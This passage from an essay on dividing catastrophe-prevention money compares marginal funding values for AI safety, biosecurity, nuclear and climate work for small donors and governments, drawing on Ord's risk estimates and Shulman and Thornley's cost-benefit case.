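Supporters of general resilience would rather fund protection that works against many dangers, such as ALLFED's plans for feeding people after a disaster. Another reason for this approach, given in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, is that the four risks don't cover everything. Ord puts unforeseen risks from human activity at 1 in 30, and a mixed group that includes nanotechnology and lasting dystopias at 1 in 50. If those risks were as tractable as the rest, the rule would set aside about 27 per cent of the budget for them. Nobody can run a programme against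 an unforeseen danger, so the post suggests broader work, such as improving how institutions make decisions.

A broad measure that slightly reduces every risk on that longer list would deserve as much money as the whole pandemic field if it were only 17 per cent as tractable against each risk as specialised work. Food stores and shelters do little against a hostile AI, so for them AI comes off the list and the threshold rises to 37 per cent. Better institutions might help against AI too, but it is much harder to tell whether a grant has improved an institution than whether it has stocked a food store.

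Some critics reject ranking by risk altogether. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can separate risks from risk factors, and others think forecasts of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide governments. These are strong objections to insisting on a share of 75 per cent rather than 60, but a funder without probabilities still has to divide the money. If Ord's figures were right and tractability were 0.1 throughout, an even four-way split would lower the chance of surviving the century by about one percentage point. That is roughly ten times the direct risk he assigns to nuclear war, but a modest loss to somebody who thinks his figures may be badly wrong.

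### A small donor

Someone giving a few thousand dollars can't change the totals, so the ideal shares matter less to her than what the next dollar would do at current spending. The value of that dollar is proportional to the risk's tractability times its probability, divided by current spending on it. In the table, tractability is treated as equal across the risks, Ord's probabilities are treated as current, and the value of the next dollar for AI safety is set to 1. The rows for philanthropy use Coefficient Giving's 2026 figures for AI and biosecurity, the 2021 total for nuclear issues and the low end of the range for climate.

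| Field | Existing spending counted | Value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $1 billion, philanthropy | 1 |
| Biosecurity | $150 million, philanthropy | 2.1 |
| Biosecurity | $3.15 billion, with the US government | 0.1 |
| Nuclear, direct risk only | $27 million, philanthropy | 0.3 |
| Nuclear, with indirect credit | $27 million, philanthropy | 5.1 |
| Climate, direct risk only | $11.7 billion, philanthropy | 0.0008 |
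| Climate, with indirect credit | $11.7 billion, philanthropy | 0.008 |

Nuclear war got less than 1 per cent of the ideal budget, but it ranks first if the donor counts only philanthropy and accepts Ord's guess about great-power war, because the field is so small. If governments also spent $1 billion a year (an invented figure) on equivalent work, its figure of 5.1 would fall to about 0.14.

The answer therefore changes by a factor of 20 or more depending on which spending is counted. Whether to count other spending depends on whether it buys the same thing as the new money. A hospital's stock of ordinary vaccines barely reduces the value of a grant for detecting unknown pathogens, but the State Department's arms-control staff may already do much of what a think tank proposes.

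One way around the problem is to look at what goes unfunded. The nuclear funders' first open call drew nearly 500 applications and funded 12, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview, one of the funders, says it awarded $5.4 million out of more than $68 million in promising proposals. Longview is also looking for donors, so it has an incentive to rate proposals highly, but a gap that wide suggests that a small additional nuclear grant could go to a project not much worse than those that won.

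Whichever field offers the most value per dollar, a small donor has little reason to split her money, because her own gift hardly reduces the value of the next dollar there. She does have reason to check each year whether that field is still the best choice. If Coefficient Giving were the whole AI safety field, the growth in its spending since 2024 would have cut the value of the next dollar to less than a fifth of what it was, unless the risk or the opportunities had grown as well. A foundation that size, like a government, has to account for how its own spending changes the total in each field.

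### A government

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if they give no weight to future generations. They use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They propose a package for the next decade that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, taking American missiles off high alert, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

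Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the reduction saves about 181,500 American lives on average. The lowest value of a statistical life that the Department of Transportation uses is $7 million, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans alive today. With less cautious inputs, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

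The argument's weak point is its assumption that the package would reduce the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this mainly as a low bar, since it means preventing a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 possible versions of the decade. On their cautious inputs, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, which is 3 per cent of the 1.85 per cent risk they estimate for the decade. That seems a low bar, but if the true risk were a tenth as large, the package would have to remove a third of it to break even. Their preferred figure of 0.5 points requires the package to remove more than a quarter of the risk they estimate.

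The pandemic measures can be justified without any of these forecasts, even to a finance ministry that dismisses extinction risk. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year, and the measures cost less than that.

Shulman and Thornley's package divides money very differently from the four-risk rule. Of the $320 billion they itemise, about 94 per cent goes to biosecurity, and AI and nuclear work get at most $10 billion each. Biosecurity gets more because its projects cost more: a national system for sampling wastewater costs over $10 billion a year to run, while treaties and research are cheap. The rule assumes that each field's tractability stays the same as its funding grows, which is unlikely when a government multiplies a budget by ten. The $10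 billion for AI over a decade is also no more than Coefficient Giving would give in that time at its 2026 rate, so either the field can use far more than Shulman and Thornley supposed or its best opportunities already have funding.

A government has to allow for this decline in the value of its later dollars. If it added $10 billion a year to the $1 billion already spent on AI safety, and tractability were 0.1, AI risk would fall from 10 per cent to 7.9 per cent, but the last dollar would do only a fourteenth as much good as the first. The government should therefore fund several fields at once, even if a small donor with the same beliefs should fund only one.

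Successful measures can make each other less useful, as successive layers of defence do. Shulman and Thornley use this to argue that a government following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to future generations. The second government would move some money from nuclear work to AI and pandemics, but the best projects in those fields would already have funding.

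Refuges are the main exception, because they would save few people alive today but might let humanity recover. Shulman and Thornley suggest paying for them with money citizens would give for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 each per year, that would raise $1.65 billion a year.

Governments can do some things that donors can't, most clearly in climate policy. Replacing fossil fuels would cost any one country more than that country would gain, but Shulman and Thornley think it is worth the cost for a group of countries that agree to act together. Governments can also ease the rivalry that most of the indirect credit for nuclear work depends on. A donor can pay for talks between retired officials, but only governments can sign a treaty, and signing costs them very little money.

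If governments adopted such a package, another $30 billion a year for biosecurity would make the next dollar spent there about a tenth as useful as it is now, even counting what the American government already spends. Small donors who had favoured biosecurity would then usually do better to support AI safety, or whatever the package had left out.
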